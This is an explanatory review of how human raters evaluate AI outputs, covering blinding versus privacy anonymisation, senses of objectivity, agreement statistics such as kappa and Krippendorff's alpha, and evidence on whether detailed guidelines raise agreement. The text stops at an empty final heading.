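# Anonymisation and Rater Guidelines in Human Evaluation of AI Outputs: Agreement, Privacy, Bias and Objectivity

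## What are anonymisation and rater guidelines supposed to secure?

In artificial intelligence research, human evaluation means asking people to judge a model's outputs. Researchers rely on it where a computer program cannot easily do the scoring. A summary, a piece of advice or a reply to a patient can be good in many wordings, so there is no answer key to compare it with. Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Illusions of the Gold Standard* that researchers now also use human judgements to check "LLM judges", language models that score the outputs of other models. A fault in the human ratings can then carry over into the automated ones.

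Raters may favour a model because of who made it, and two raters may understand "a good answer" differently. To address the first problem, researchers commonly use blinding, which means hiding the source of an output (the model or person that produced it) from raters. Many papers call this anonymising. To address the second, researchers give raters guidelines, which are written instructions that set out definitions, criteria, a scale, examples and rules for difficult cases. Papers that report these safeguards often call the resulting judgements objective. It is hard to assess whether the safeguards justify that description, because researchers use "anonymised" to mean three different things and "objective" to mean at least four.

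### How a human evaluation runs

Suppose a clinic wants to know which of two chatbots, A and B, gives patients better answers. Staff put the same 100 questions to both chatbots and collect 200 answers. They ask three nurses to judge the answers as raters (papers also call them annotators, evaluators or labellers). Staff also write guidelines for the nurses.

The nurses can score each answer separately, say from 1 to 5, which yields 600 scores. Or they can compare the two answers to each question side by side and pick the better one, which yields 300 choices. An item is what a rater judges at one time, either a single answer or a pair. Scores and choices carry different information. If both chatbots give dangerous advice, a nurse who scores can give each answer a 1, while a nurse who chooses can only pick a winner or, if the staff allow it, declare a tie.

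Last, the staff combine the judgements. With scores, they would usually take averages, and might find that A gets 4.2 and B gets 3.9. With choices, they could take a majority vote on each question, and might find that A wins 57 questions, B wins 35, and 8 have no winner. The vote discards the margin of each win, so a question that A wins by two to one counts as much as one it wins by three to none.

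Published studies follow the same steps. *A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare* (Tam, Sivarajkumar and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 142 studies and divided the work into planning; implementation and adjudication (settling disagreements); and scoring and review. *Identification of quality and safety concerns in AI chatbot responses* (Babun and Oluş, 2026) resembles the clinic's study. Two anaesthesiologists wrote 30 questions that patients ask about sedation, the team put each one to ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot and kept only the first reply, and ten anaesthesiologists scored all 90 answers from 1 to 5. In *Generative Interfaces for Language Models* (2025), by contrast, 428 people from the online platform Prolific compared pairs of user interfaces, with three raters per pair, and the researchers used the majority choice.

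Some teams also train raters before scoring begins. In *Performance Evaluation of GPT-5, Grok 4, and DeepSeek R1*, which compares how models interpret blood counts, four raters had to agree before they could score real items. They practised on 20 reports and repeated the exercise until they reached consensus and a kappa of at least 0.7 (kappa measures agreement, corrected for chance).

### What the guidelines contain

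Guidelines vary considerably in how much they define in advance. The scale that Babun and Oluş printed consists of five labels, from "very inappropriate" to "highly appropriate", and the specialist decides what makes an answer only "partially appropriate". *Evaluation and comparison of large language model responses to patient questions*, on answers about human papillomavirus, gave its five gynaecologists more detailed guidance, in a table that defines each criterion and attaches a description, or anchor, to every score. For accuracy, a 3 means partly correct but with important limitations, and a 4 means generally correct with only minor omissions.

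Some guidelines also include worked examples and tests of understanding. Outside raters for *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), a benchmark of advice from language models, received anchors, worked examples and a comprehension check from its manual. The manual also includes a warning to raters that the team will not accept ratings that depart from the guidelines. *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (2025), a scheme for grading how well researchers document their data, has separate checks for instructions, for examples and for rubrics, which break the guidelines into criteria with a score for each.

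Some guidelines rank the criteria too. In *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (2025), four computer science students gave each response one quality score from 1 to 5, weighing fluency first, then relevance, then substance. That order was a choice, and a team with other purposes might have put relevance first. Readers often cannot examine such choices. Mei and colleagues found guidelines in only about half of the papers they analysed.

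### Three things that researchers call anonymised

In the clinic's study, blinding would mean that the nurses do not know which chatbot wrote which answer. Its aim is impartiality, which means that the maker's name and other irrelevant facts do not sway the score. *How well do large language models answer postoperative lumbar fusion questions?* describes a careful version. The first author collected 90 answers, removed anything that identified the model, shuffled them and put them into a uniform template without changing the wording. That author did no rating and kept the key linking answers to models until scoring was over. The raters also did not know the study's hypothesis. However, the template left the models' own paragraphs, lists and headings in place.

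In privacy law and research ethics, anonymisation means changing data so that nobody can identify the people in it by any means that someone is reasonably likely to use. The clinic would need it if its 100 questions came from real patients, who mention their names, their children or the date of an operation. The checklist in *HumaniBench* (2025), a framework for evaluating models that handle images and text, includes an item on whether researchers have removed or anonymised GPS data, timestamps and licence plates.

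Raters are the third group whose identity a study may conceal. The twelve computer scientists who rated dialogues for *F-Actor* (2026) knew that the team would publish their ratings but keep their identities anonymous. In *Accuracy and empathy of AI-based conversational chatbots*, eight dental specialists filled in an online form that asked for no identifying information except their professional role. Anonymity protects raters and may make them franker, but it does not affect whether they know which chatbot they are rating. It also does not give them guidance on how to rate, and the dental specialists had no calibration session or standard examples.

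The three also differ in how long they have to last. Blinding has to end after the last score is in, because the staff need the key to learn whether A or B did better. Patients, however, are at risk for as long as a key to their identities exists. Replacing their names with codes while someone keeps the list that links the two is only pseudonymisation, and whoever holds the list can undo it.

A study can therefore succeed at one of these and fail at, or not attempt, another. The clinic could remove the chatbots' names from every answer but leave the patients' names in every question. *You Only Anonymize What Is Not Intent-Relevant* (2026) compared methods of removing private details from text. The raters were blinded to which method had produced each version, and the order was random. But they also saw the original text, private details included, because they could hardly judge the rewriting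 without it.

Loose use of "anonymised" hides the difference between concealing a chatbot's name and protecting patients' privacy. Babun and Oluş call their 90 answers anonymised because they had removed the chatbots' names. They use the word again in their ethics statement, next to the rule that studies without human participants or identifiable personal data need no review board approval. Patients' privacy was safe because the study used no patient data, not because the chatbots' names had been removed.

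### What "objective" can mean

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* begins with objectivity as faithfulness to the facts. In this sense, a claim is objective only if it correctly describes some part of the world. The entry also discusses objectivity as freedom from personal bias, which requires that results not depend on the researcher's preferences or experiences.

*The Irreducible Complexity of Objectivity* (Douglas, 2004) distinguishes eight senses of objectivity by what one would inspect to check each, and several apply well to the clinic's nurses. A verdict has concordant objectivity when competent observers, each relying on their own judgement, agree on it, as when all three nurses prefer A's answer to question 12. Detached objectivity concerns how one person reasons, and requires them not to let a wish take the place of evidence. For example, a nurse who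 admires the company behind A shows detached objectivity by still marking A down for a wrong dose. Douglas does not ask for the absence of all values, and a nurse can properly make the value judgement that a missing warning sign is worse than a clumsy sentence.

A process is procedurally objective if it gives the same result no matter who carries it out. Douglas's example is a multiple-choice test, which any marker with the key will mark alike. The historians Lorraine Daston and Peter Galison described a related ideal in the history of scientific images, mechanical objectivity, which is the attempt to replace individual discretion with fixed routine. Detailed rater guidelines have the same aim and the same limit. Douglas points out that a rigid procedure removes individual judgement but not values, because whoever designs the procedure builds values into it. The students who put fluency before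 relevance, for example, were applying someone else's priorities.

Raters can be impartial, interchangeable and in agreement, and still be wrong. A marker with a faulty answer key gives every student who ticked the same boxes the same wrong mark. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from the history of the thermometer. Early investigators could not test whether air or mercury expands evenly as it warms, because they would have needed a thermometer they already knew to be right. They preferred air thermometers because these agreed best with one another. That gave them a reliable instrument, though not necessarily the one that best tracked the real temperature. Researchers who collect ratings of open-ended text are in a similar position, because they have no answer key to check the ratings against.

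Douglas also argues that agreement between people who use their own judgement is stronger evidence than agreement between people who follow a fixed procedure, because the first group had more room to disagree. If the nurses agree after studying several pages of rules, some of that agreement comes from the rules. But without guidelines the nurses may be answering different questions, one thinking of medical accuracy and another of kindness, and then neither their agreement nor their disagreement is easy to interpret. It seems, then, that guidelines can make ratings comparable, but that agreement among raters who follow them cannot show whether the guidelines are sound.

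### What studies claim and what they have evidence for

Babun and Oluş write that they hid the chatbots' names to reduce bias and "ensure objective assessment of response quality". On a modest reading, this means impartial assessment. Removing the names and randomising the order of the answers is a sensible procedure for that, but they report no check on whether the ten specialists could still guess the source. The article gives less evidence of agreement within the panel. It names Cronbach's alpha as the measure of the specialists' consistency but doesn't give its value. The kappas it does give (0.90 for a safety checklist and 0.67 for the severity of made-up or unsupported statements) measure agreement between two reviewers who did that separate work.

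In a stronger sense, an assessment of quality is objective only if it is correct, and the checklist provides a rough independent test of that. It lists ten things a patient should hear about sedation, such as fasting beforehand and not driving afterwards. Gemini's answers averaged 4.73 out of 5 from the panel but omitted 69 per cent of these points. Copilot scored 4.01 and omitted 75 per cent, while ChatGPT scored 2.89 and omitted 81 per cent. The panel's ranking matches the checklist's, which supports the ratings, but Gemini's near-perfect score does not mean that its answers were complete. The checklist is harsh, because every answer had to mention all ten points explicitly, even when the patient had asked about something narrower.

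*Assessing the clinical applicability of large language models for microwave ablation guidance* also claims impartiality, but without blinding. Its three radiologists knew which model had written each answer, because the team thought experts would recognise the models by their style anyway. But the team did convert all answers to plain text "to ensure an objective assessment". Where the radiologists disagreed, they met, discussed and scored again. Douglas counts agreement reached through discussion as a distinct sense of objectivity. Discussion can expose one person's mistake, but the agreement it produces is not evidence that the three radiologists reached the same view separately.

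Papers that rely on guidelines usually offer agreement as evidence but draw a broader conclusion from it. In *The Oracle and The Prism*, Zhang (2025) gave raters detailed guidelines for consistency and objectivity, hid the models' identities and reported Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters. Zhang then used the ratings to support a finding that a small model explains film and restaurant recommendations more faithfully than the large model it learned from. Faithfulness here means being correct about the user's history, which kappa does not measure. *VoxPrivacy* (2026), a benchmark of how speech models handle private information, takes high agreement as confirmation that the guidelines were clear and that the labels were a "solid ground truth". But the raters were told to apply exactly the same decision logic as the LLM judge whose verdicts their labels would validate.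 If that logic misclassifies some kind of answer, the raters and the judge will make the same mistake.

*MemCog* (2026), a paper on memory in conversational agents, used student volunteers from the researchers' own institution as raters. In the appendix, the team claims that the raters' demographic characteristics have "negligible influence" on the scores because the criteria were fixed beforehand. This is a claim of procedural objectivity, which treats raters as interchangeable. It may be true for this task, but the appendix does not report the comparison needed to show it, in which raters of different backgrounds score the same items using the same criteria.

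In *Paper2Web* (2025), six of the paper's authors rated websites that various systems had built from scientific articles, after tutorials meant to make them objective. They needed to be detached because their own system was among the competitors. Their ratings gave it 3.16 for interactivity, compared with 2.43 for the next best automated method. A multimodal model scoring the same quality gave the authors' system 1.39, slightly below several rivals. People may notice interactive features that the model misses, or the authors may have favoured their own system. A tutorial cannot rule out either explanation, but a second set of ratings from people with no stake in the result would at least have helped.

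## What does agreement between raters measure?

Agreement statistics such as kappa measure how often raters give the same judgement on the same item. Researchers can calculate them in several ways, and agreement for the same set of ratings can look strong or weak depending on the method.

### Percentage agreement and kappa

Percentage agreement is the number of items on which two raters agree, divided by the number they both rated. If two nurses give the same label to 90 of 100 chatbot answers, their agreement is 90 per cent. Some of that agreement may be due to chance, and *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (Artstein and Poesio, 2008) shows how much chance agreement can vary. Two people who choose between two labels at random will agree on half the items, but with three labels they will agree on only a third. If both choose at random but use one label 95 per cent of the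 time, they will agree on 90.5 per cent of items, so an observed agreement of 90 per cent would be slightly worse than chance.

Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for luck when two raters sort items into categories:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often the two raters would match if each assigned labels at random but used each label as often as they actually did. Kappa divides the raters' agreement above this chance level by the maximum possible agreement above it. Kappa is 1 when the raters agree perfectly, 0 when they agree as often as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less often than that.

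Suppose the two nurses label 100 answers "good" or "bad". Here are two possible results, one from a set where most answers seem good and one from an evenly mixed set.

| | Lopsided set | Balanced set |
|---|---|---|
| Both nurses choose "good" | 85 | 45 |
| Both nurses choose "bad" | 5 | 45 |
| Only nurse 1 chooses "good" | 5 | 5 |
| Only nurse 2 chooses "good" | 5 | 5 |
| Observed agreement | 90% | 90% |
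| Expected agreement | 82% | 50% |
| Kappa | 0.44 | 0.80 |

In the lopsided set, each nurse calls 90 answers good and 10 bad. By chance, they would both choose "good" for 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 per cent of answers and "bad" for 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 per cent, so they would agree on 82 per cent. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. In the balanced set, each nurse uses each label 50 times, so they would agree on 50 per cent by chance, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.80.

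The nurses disagree ten times in both sets. But when one nurse marks an answer as bad, the other confirms it only half the time (5 out of 10) in the lopsided set, compared with nine times out of ten in the balanced set. A clinic that wants to catch dangerous answers needs to know this, and the 90 per cent agreement figure doesn't show it. For this reason, Artstein and Poesio defend kappa's behaviour on lopsided data, which other writers call a paradox. They argue that when one category is rare, the test of reliability is whether raters can agree on the rare cases.

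But a low kappa does not mean that most of the labels are wrong. The nurses could be right about all 85 answers that they both call good. Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026) give a real example in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*. Two examiners graded the left eyes of 60 dogs to decide whether each dog was fit to breed. They agreed on 53 of them (88 per cent), but only one of those shared verdicts was a "no", and kappa was 0.18. When the team rearranged the numbers so that the 53 agreements split almost evenly between "yes" and "no", kappa rose to 0.77.

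Kowalska and colleagues suggest also reporting agreement for each category. For the dogs, it was 94 per cent for "yes" and 22 per cent for "no". Another option is Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently and, as James (2026) notes in *Counting on Consensus*, tends to be more stable when one category dominates. For the nurses' lopsided set, AC1 is 0.88. A paper could therefore report 90 per cent, 0.88 or 0.44 for the same 100 answers, and readers would need the underlying counts to see why the figures differ.

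### More raters and finer scales

Cohen's kappa covers only two raters. With three or more, researchers often use Fleiss' kappa, which requires the same number of ratings for every item. It is based on the share of rater pairs that agree on each item. If all three nurses prefer chatbot A's answer, all three pairs agree, but if they split two to one, only one pair does. The average share over all items is the observed agreement, and the expected agreement is calculated from how often the raters as a group used each label. As with Cohen's kappa, lopsided data lower the coefficient.

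Neither version distinguishes small disagreements from large ones. That is acceptable for "good" and "bad", but on a scale from 1 to 5 a gap between 4 and 5 matters less than a gap between 1 and 5. For two raters there is a weighted form of Cohen's kappa that gives partial credit for near misses. Krippendorff's alpha is more general, and starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

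With alpha, the researcher decides how much each kind of disagreement counts. If the researcher squares the gap between two scores, a 4 and a 5 contribute 1 to the disagreement, while a 1 and a 5 contribute 16. Alpha also works with any number of raters and with missing ratings, so it suits online studies in which each person rates only some of the items. In *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, Hayes and Krippendorff (2007) proposed alpha as the standard measure. Artstein and Poesio point out a drawback, which is that different weightings of the gaps give different alphas for the same data.

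Chance correction makes a large difference in chatbot evaluation. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) examined MT-bench, a benchmark in which people compare two models' conversations and pick the better one or declare a tie. The human raters matched the majority's choice 82.7 per cent of the time, but their alpha was only 0.478. Haldar and Hockenmaier attribute the gap to chance agreement, but some of it may arise because the first figure compares raters with the majority and the second compares them with one another.

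Some common statistics do not measure agreement in this sense. If one nurse always scores one point below another, their scores correlate perfectly although they never give the same score. James notes that Cronbach's alpha, which Babun and Oluş used for their ten anaesthesiologists, also fails to distinguish consistency from absolute agreement. The distinction matters a good deal if the clinic plans to approve every answer that scores at least 4, but hardly matters if it only wants to rank the two chatbots.

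### Where the thresholds come from

Many papers describe their kappa with a word such as "substantial". These labels come from *The measurement of observer agreement for categorical data* (Landis and Koch, 1977), a statistics article that used a clinical diagnosis as its example. On its scale, values up to 0.20 are slight, up to 0.40 fair, up to 0.60 moderate, up to 0.80 substantial, and anything higher almost perfect.

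Researchers who study language more often follow a stricter convention from content analysis, the systematic coding of texts and other media. In 1980, Klaus Krippendorff suggested that values above 0.8 were good and values between 0.67 and 0.8 allowed tentative conclusions. Jean Carletta introduced these thresholds to computational linguistics in an influential 1996 paper. According to Artstein and Poesio, Krippendorff proposed the lower limit very cautiously and later treated 0.8 as the minimum for any serious purpose.

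The same result can therefore be described quite differently. Babun and Oluş report a kappa of 0.67 for the severity of chatbots' false or unsupported statements. This is "substantial" on Landis and Koch's scale, but only just reaches the level at which Krippendorff once allowed tentative conclusions. The formula for kappa gives no basis for choosing between these descriptions, and Artstein and Poesio call the choice of an adequate level "little more than a black art".

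Fixed thresholds also don't adjust for the mix of items. The nurses' 90 per cent agreement counts as moderate in the lopsided set and substantial in the balanced one. With only 100 answers, the estimate is also rough. A standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the lopsided set runs from about 0.16 to 0.73, or from "slight" to "substantial". James recommends that researchers report such intervals. Showing that agreement is better than chance is a much weaker result, which Cohen considered trivial.

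It is better to judge a kappa value by what the ratings are for, as *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* suggests. A kappa of 0.6 might be enough to compare the average friendliness of two chatbots over thousands of answers, but it would be a poor basis for deciding whether a single answer about a drug dose is safe.

### Agreement without accuracy

Agreement statistics are evidence of reliability, meaning that repeating the measurement would give much the same result. Validity is a separate property, which is whether the measurement captures what it is meant to. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* classes agreement between raters as reliability and agreement with a gold standard (an answer already accepted as correct) as validity.

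Suppose two raters try to pick the more accurate answer in each of 100 pairs. Both always pick the longer answer, a preference researchers have also seen in real raters, so they agree on all 100 pairs. If the longer answer appears equally often on the left and right of the screen, their kappa is 1, the maximum. But if the longer answer is the more accurate one in only 60 pairs, both raters are right 60 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent for tossing a coin.

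If a third rater joins who checks the facts and is always right, this rater will agree with each of the others on only 60 pairs, and average agreement between raters will fall from 100 to 73 per cent. A majority vote would overrule the third rater in all 40 pairs where the longer answer is wrong. If the study dropped this rater as an outlier, agreement would return to 100 per cent.

Oversimplified or biased guidelines can also cause high agreement, according to James. Artstein and Poesio add that experts who have long worked together may agree because they know what the research is for, rather than because they are following the written instructions. The same concern applies to the six authors who rated websites for *Paper2Web*.

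Agreement is stronger evidence of correctness when raters start from different positions. Artstein and Poesio give the example of two stock analysts, an optimist and a pessimist. They will agree less often than two optimists would, but when both recommend buying a stock, the advice deserves more trust. A statistic calculated from the ratings alone can't show how much the raters' habits and assumptions overlap.

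### Why raters disagree

Low agreement is hard to interpret for a different reason. Suppose that two nurses agree on 90 of 100 answers in an evenly mixed set, with a kappa of 0.80. Any of the following could produce that result:

- The guidelines do not say how to treat correct answers that lack a source. There are ten of these, and the nurses adopt opposite rules.
- One nurse is tired and clicks at random on 20 answers, matching the other by luck on ten of them.
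- Twenty answers are so borderline that both nurses have to guess, and their guesses match on ten.
- Ten answers describe rare complications in detail. One nurse thinks that patients should hear about them, while the other thinks that the detail will frighten people away from treatment they need.

The clinic should respond differently in each case. It could rewrite the guidelines, replace or rest the tired nurse, or ask a specialist about the borderline answers. The dispute about frightening detail may have no correct resolution, and a majority vote would hide it. *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) argues that researchers should keep such variation as information, because sometimes more than one answer is plausible. That is a good reason not to treat every disagreement as an error, but it doesn't help anyone tell a considered rating from a careless one.

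Comparing individual raters can narrow down the possible explanations for an overall agreement figure. *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026) reports that three experienced raters agreed on whether a text contained stigma for 62 per cent of items. In the next round, with a newcomer on the panel, the figure fell to 39 per cent. A pairwise comparison showed that the newcomer had marked 66.7 per cent of items as stigmatising, while the two returning raters had marked 30.0 and 24.7 per cent. The newcomer evidently had a lower threshold, but the sample was small and the comparison does not show whose threshold was right.

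A single coefficient can also hide differences in agreement between criteria. Haldar and Hockenmaier reanalysed SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries with human scores. Experts' alpha was 0.80 for whether a summary was factually consistent with its source, but only 0.40 for whether it covered the relevant points. Agreement between experts and crowdworkers never exceeded 0.25 on any criterion. In a later handbook chapter, Artstein recommends using agreement studies to explore patterns like these instead of just accepting or rejecting a set of guidelines.

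### Do raters agree with themselves?

Researchers can learn more about disagreement by showing raters the same items again later. A rater with a firm but unusual view should repeat it, while one who was guessing often will not. Few researchers collect this information. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found only 56 that reported it, though many of the others had no need to. Some of the 56 repeated items within a single session, when raters may remember what they chose.

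Abercrombie and colleagues had sixteen people recruited online label 50 items for each of four tasks, such as deciding whether a text was offensive, and then label them all again two weeks later. People repeated their own label 74.2 per cent of the time (kappa 0.23), while two different people chose the same label 66.7 per cent of the time (kappa 0.04). These figures are probably lower than they would be for ordinary material, because the team had chosen items on which earlier raters disagreed. Still, if disagreement came mainly from firm differences of view, the gap between the two percentages should be much wider.

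The team hoped to use the two kinds of agreement to separate the causes of disagreement. If raters were consistent with themselves but differed from one another, the item would be subjective. If they were consistent in neither way, it would be ambiguous or difficult. To test this, two researchers classified the items as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. Their classifications had no significant relationship with either kind of agreement. The scheme may be wrong, or the test may have been too weak, since the two researchers struggled to agree with each other (kappas from 0.02 to 0.47 across the tasks).

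Self-agreement also depends heavily on the task. In *Correction as Annotation* (2026), one expert labelled the grammar of medieval Latin documents and made the same decision more than 99 per cent of the time when a phrase came up again weeks or months later. The documents are full of stock phrases, and the paper treats this figure as an upper limit. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), one expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and named the function of each. Months later, the expert divided the myths in much the same places but often named the segments' functions differently.

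In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters scored some pairs of chatbot responses a second time after a delay, with the order reversed. Their scores moved by an average of 0.21 to 0.33 points on a five-point scale. The paper describes this as high stability, which is fair if raters used the whole scale but less impressive if most scores fell within a point of one another.

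Haldar and Hockenmaier found no data on human self-agreement in the benchmarks for testing LLM judges. They measured the judges' consistency instead, running three open models three times each with identical settings. On MT-bench, alphas ranged from 0.27 to 0.56, and the most consistent model gave the same verdict all three times in only 61.3 per cent of cases. On SummaC, which tests whether summaries are faithful to their sources, alphas ranged from 0.33 to 0.79. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer judges may be more consistent.

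Switching off the random sampling that makes a model's output vary, so that each judge would repeat itself exactly, did not make the judges more accurate. The best judge scored 79.2 per cent against human labels on SummaC with sampling off, compared with an average of 79.4 per cent for a single run with sampling on. A majority vote over its three runs with sampling on scored 80.6 per cent.

### What low agreement can rule out

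Defenders of agreement statistics reasonably reply that low agreement limits how valid ratings can be, because raters who contradict one another cannot all be right. Hayes and Krippendorff hold that researchers must show such data to be reliable before conclusions drawn from them deserve trust.

When two raters choose between two labels, only one of which is correct for each item, low agreement rules out high average accuracy. Exactly one rater is wrong each time they disagree. If they agree on 70 of 100 items, they make at least 30 errors between them, so their average accuracy cannot be above 85 per cent. It could be as low as 15 per cent, if they are wrong on every item where they agree. With 100 per cent agreement, average accuracy could be anything from 0 to 100 per cent, so high agreement does not show that the raters are accurate.

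Even this limit applies to individual ratings and not to a panel's combined verdict. If three raters are each right 80 per cent of the time, make their mistakes independently, and see two equally common labels, any two of them will agree on 68 per cent of items. That gives a kappa of 0.36, which Landis and Koch would call only fair. Yet their majority vote will be right about 90 per cent of the time, because the other two raters usually outvote one rater's mistake. The raters who always chose the longer answer had a perfect kappa, but their combined verdict was right 60 per cent of the time because they all made the same mistakes.

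## Do detailed guidelines make raters agree?

Guidelines can greatly increase agreement when they settle cases that raters would otherwise judge differently. But longer guidelines do not always do this, and experts using very detailed criteria may still disagree on more than a fifth of their judgements.

### The same posts with three sets of instructions

The clearest evidence comes from Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*. They randomly assigned 60 people to three groups of 20, and everyone labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The first group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The second had detailed guidelines and answered "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" The third answered the same question but had only a short definition of hate speech.

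| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Own view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Short definition only | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Two people with the detailed guidelines disagreed about 6 per cent of the time, compared with 26 per cent for two people giving their own views. The third group shows that the formal wording of the question did not cause the improvement. Its members agreed no more than people who gave their own views, and the two groups did not differ systematically in which posts they disagreed about. Röttger and colleagues infer that raters who receive only a short definition fall back on their own opinions.

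The kappas in the first and third groups are low because people in both groups used one of the two labels far more than the other. The figures imply that they chose it about 80 per cent of the time, so they would have agreed on about two thirds of the posts by chance.

Raters in some chatbot evaluations, including Babun and Oluş's, get even less guidance than the third group had. The effect may be smaller when the raters are medical specialists, who probably share more assumptions about good advice than the public does about hate speech.

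### Applying a standard or giving an opinion

Röttger and colleagues ran the experiment to illustrate two ways of collecting labels. In prescriptive annotation, raters apply a single standard set by the guidelines. In descriptive annotation, they give their own views. A social media company that wants a model to enforce its content policy needs prescriptive labels, while a researcher who studies how beliefs about hate speech vary needs descriptive ones. The clinic could ask its nurses whether each answer names the listed warning signs, which is a prescriptive task, or whether they would be happy for their own patients to read it, which is a descriptive one.

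If the nurses disagree about whether an answer names the warning signs, someone has made a mistake or the list is unclear, and the clinic can correct either problem. They may also disagree about whether they would be happy for patients to read the answer because they hold different views. Röttger and colleagues argue that in that case agreement statistics measure, at best, how subjective the task is.

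Descriptive annotation also needs far more raters. Röttger and colleagues estimate that a representative picture of opinion takes dozens or even hundreds of raters per item, and cite a study that collected ratings from 641 people for only 15 examples. Three nurses cannot represent the views of their profession. A team that never decides which kind of label it wants may end up with too few raters for a survey and no common standard.

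The kappa of 0.78 shows that 20 people applied one stated belief about hate speech in much the same way, but not that the belief is right. Suppose one set of guidelines counts every slur as hateful, while another exempts slurs that people use about their own group. Two groups of raters, each following one set, could both reach a kappa of 0.78 and still give opposite labels to many of the same posts. Their kappas would not show which set is better.

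Outsiders can read a written standard and object to it if the team publishes it, but the standard can't cover everything. Röttger and colleagues note that even long legal definitions of hate speech leave room for interpretation, and that raters have to use their own judgement where the guidelines have gaps.

### How teams refine guidelines

Teams usually look for these gaps in a pilot. Kim, Kim and Aizawa (2026), in *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation*, describe the traditional procedure. Several people label the same documents, and the team measures their agreement, finds where the guidelines were ambiguous, revises them and tries again. People who join later practise on documents that already have settled labels. If they do poorly, the team retrains them or, preferably, clarifies the guidelines.

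Many guideline revisions settle a convention. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, language models took over both the labelling and the revising. Under one rule they added, when a medical abstract lists anaemia and a rash as features of a syndrome, each counts as a disease. The opposite rule might have served just as well for some purposes. The most important thing about a convention is that everyone follows the same one, so agreement is a good test of whether the rule works.

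Agreement is a weaker test when the raters have a substantive question to answer. Suppose the nurses keep disagreeing about whether chatbot answers are reassuring enough for an anxious patient. The clinic could change the criterion to "contains at least one reassuring sentence", and the nurses would probably agree almost perfectly in the next round. But a chatbot that opens every answer with "Don't worry" would get full marks. The team would keep this revision because the cycle selects for agreement, which puts criteria that require careful judgement at a disadvantage even if they are closer to what patients need.

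Kim and colleagues avoided part of this problem by comparing the models' labels with existing expert labels and discarding any guideline revision that did not bring the two closer. Teams that rate open-ended answers rarely have such labels, but they could still test their guidelines on items they didn't use to revise them. Kim and colleagues revised theirs using 10 documents and tested them on 100 others. If a team reports agreement on the items it discussed while writing the rules, the figure will probably be too high.

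Some teams select for agreement after the rating is over. *PRISM* (2025) tests a system that finds relevant passages in financial documents. For each query, experts ranked the five best passages out of a few hundred, and the team merged the rankings of the two experts who agreed most into the reference answer. That pair had a kappa of 0.65, and the other pairs agreed much less, so two experts chosen at random would probably have a lower kappa. The team reports that its main conclusions held when it built the reference answers in other ways.

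Discussion can also make it impossible to measure how often raters would have agreed independently. Auditors spent more than 1,100 hours on *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), a test of how well models do audit work. The paper reports no agreement statistic because the auditors developed much of their feedback together, over several rounds of revision, though these discussions may well have improved the benchmark.

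### When more detail helps

Two experiments from 2022 compared different instructions for the same task. Both are fairly old and concern labelling, which is simpler than rating a current model's answers.

The larger study, *Labeling instructions matter in biomedical image analysis* (Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues, 2022), had 864 raters outline medical instruments in 14,040 images from surgery. The raters were 156 professionals from four labelling companies and 708 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Their instructions were either a minimal text, an extended text with counterexamples and unusual cases, or the extended text with pictures. The researchers counted an outline as a severe error if it did not overlap the reference outline at all.

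The extended text made no significant difference compared with the minimal text. The median change in severe errors was +0.4 per cent across the five groups of workers (the four companies and Mechanical Turk). Adding pictures to the extended text reduced severe errors in every group, by 13.6 to 52.3 per cent. Most of the improvement was on difficult images, such as those with poor lighting or crossing instruments. Once a rater had found an instrument, the pictures did not significantly improve the outline.

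The choice of raters mattered even more. The odds of a severe error were 0.37 times as high with pictures as with the minimal text, but 0.09 times as high for professionals as for Mechanical Turk workers. The experiment measured accuracy, so it does not show directly whether raters agreed more with one another. The results also show that professionals can be wrong about what helps them, since those the team surveyed had expected detailed text to improve their work.

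The other experiment, in *Re-Examining Human Annotations for Interpretable NLP* (Chiang and Lee, 2022), did measure agreement. Workers saw either a film review labelled positive or negative, or a common-sense question with its answer, and marked the words that supported the label or answer. Three workers marked each of 100 reviews and 100 questions under each of seven instructions. Four instructions were vague, asking for example for words that "support" the answer. Two combined a vague instruction with four worked examples. The last told workers to mark a word if removing it would make them less confident in the answer.

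On the film reviews, workers given the removal test agreed with one another much more than workers given any other instruction. They also marked fewer words, 21 per cent of each review compared with 29 to 45 per cent under the other instructions. The test had no such advantage on the common-sense questions, perhaps because the questions were shorter and workers already agreed fairly well.

The worked examples did not raise agreement on the reviews, but they did change what people marked. Workers who saw examples with whole phrases marked 45 per cent of the words, while those who saw examples with only the essential words marked 36 per cent. Examples can therefore push raters in a particular direction, which can introduce bias, without making them more consistent.

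Pictures helped in one experiment and examples did not in the other, possibly because the pictures let raters recognise an unusual case that they had failed to recognise from a description. The examples, four marked-up film reviews, didn't show workers how to choose which words to mark in a fifth. The removal test and the detailed guidelines on hate speech both gave raters a way to decide new cases. If this explanation is right, the length of a set of guidelines is a poor predictor of agreement.

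### Disagreement that remains

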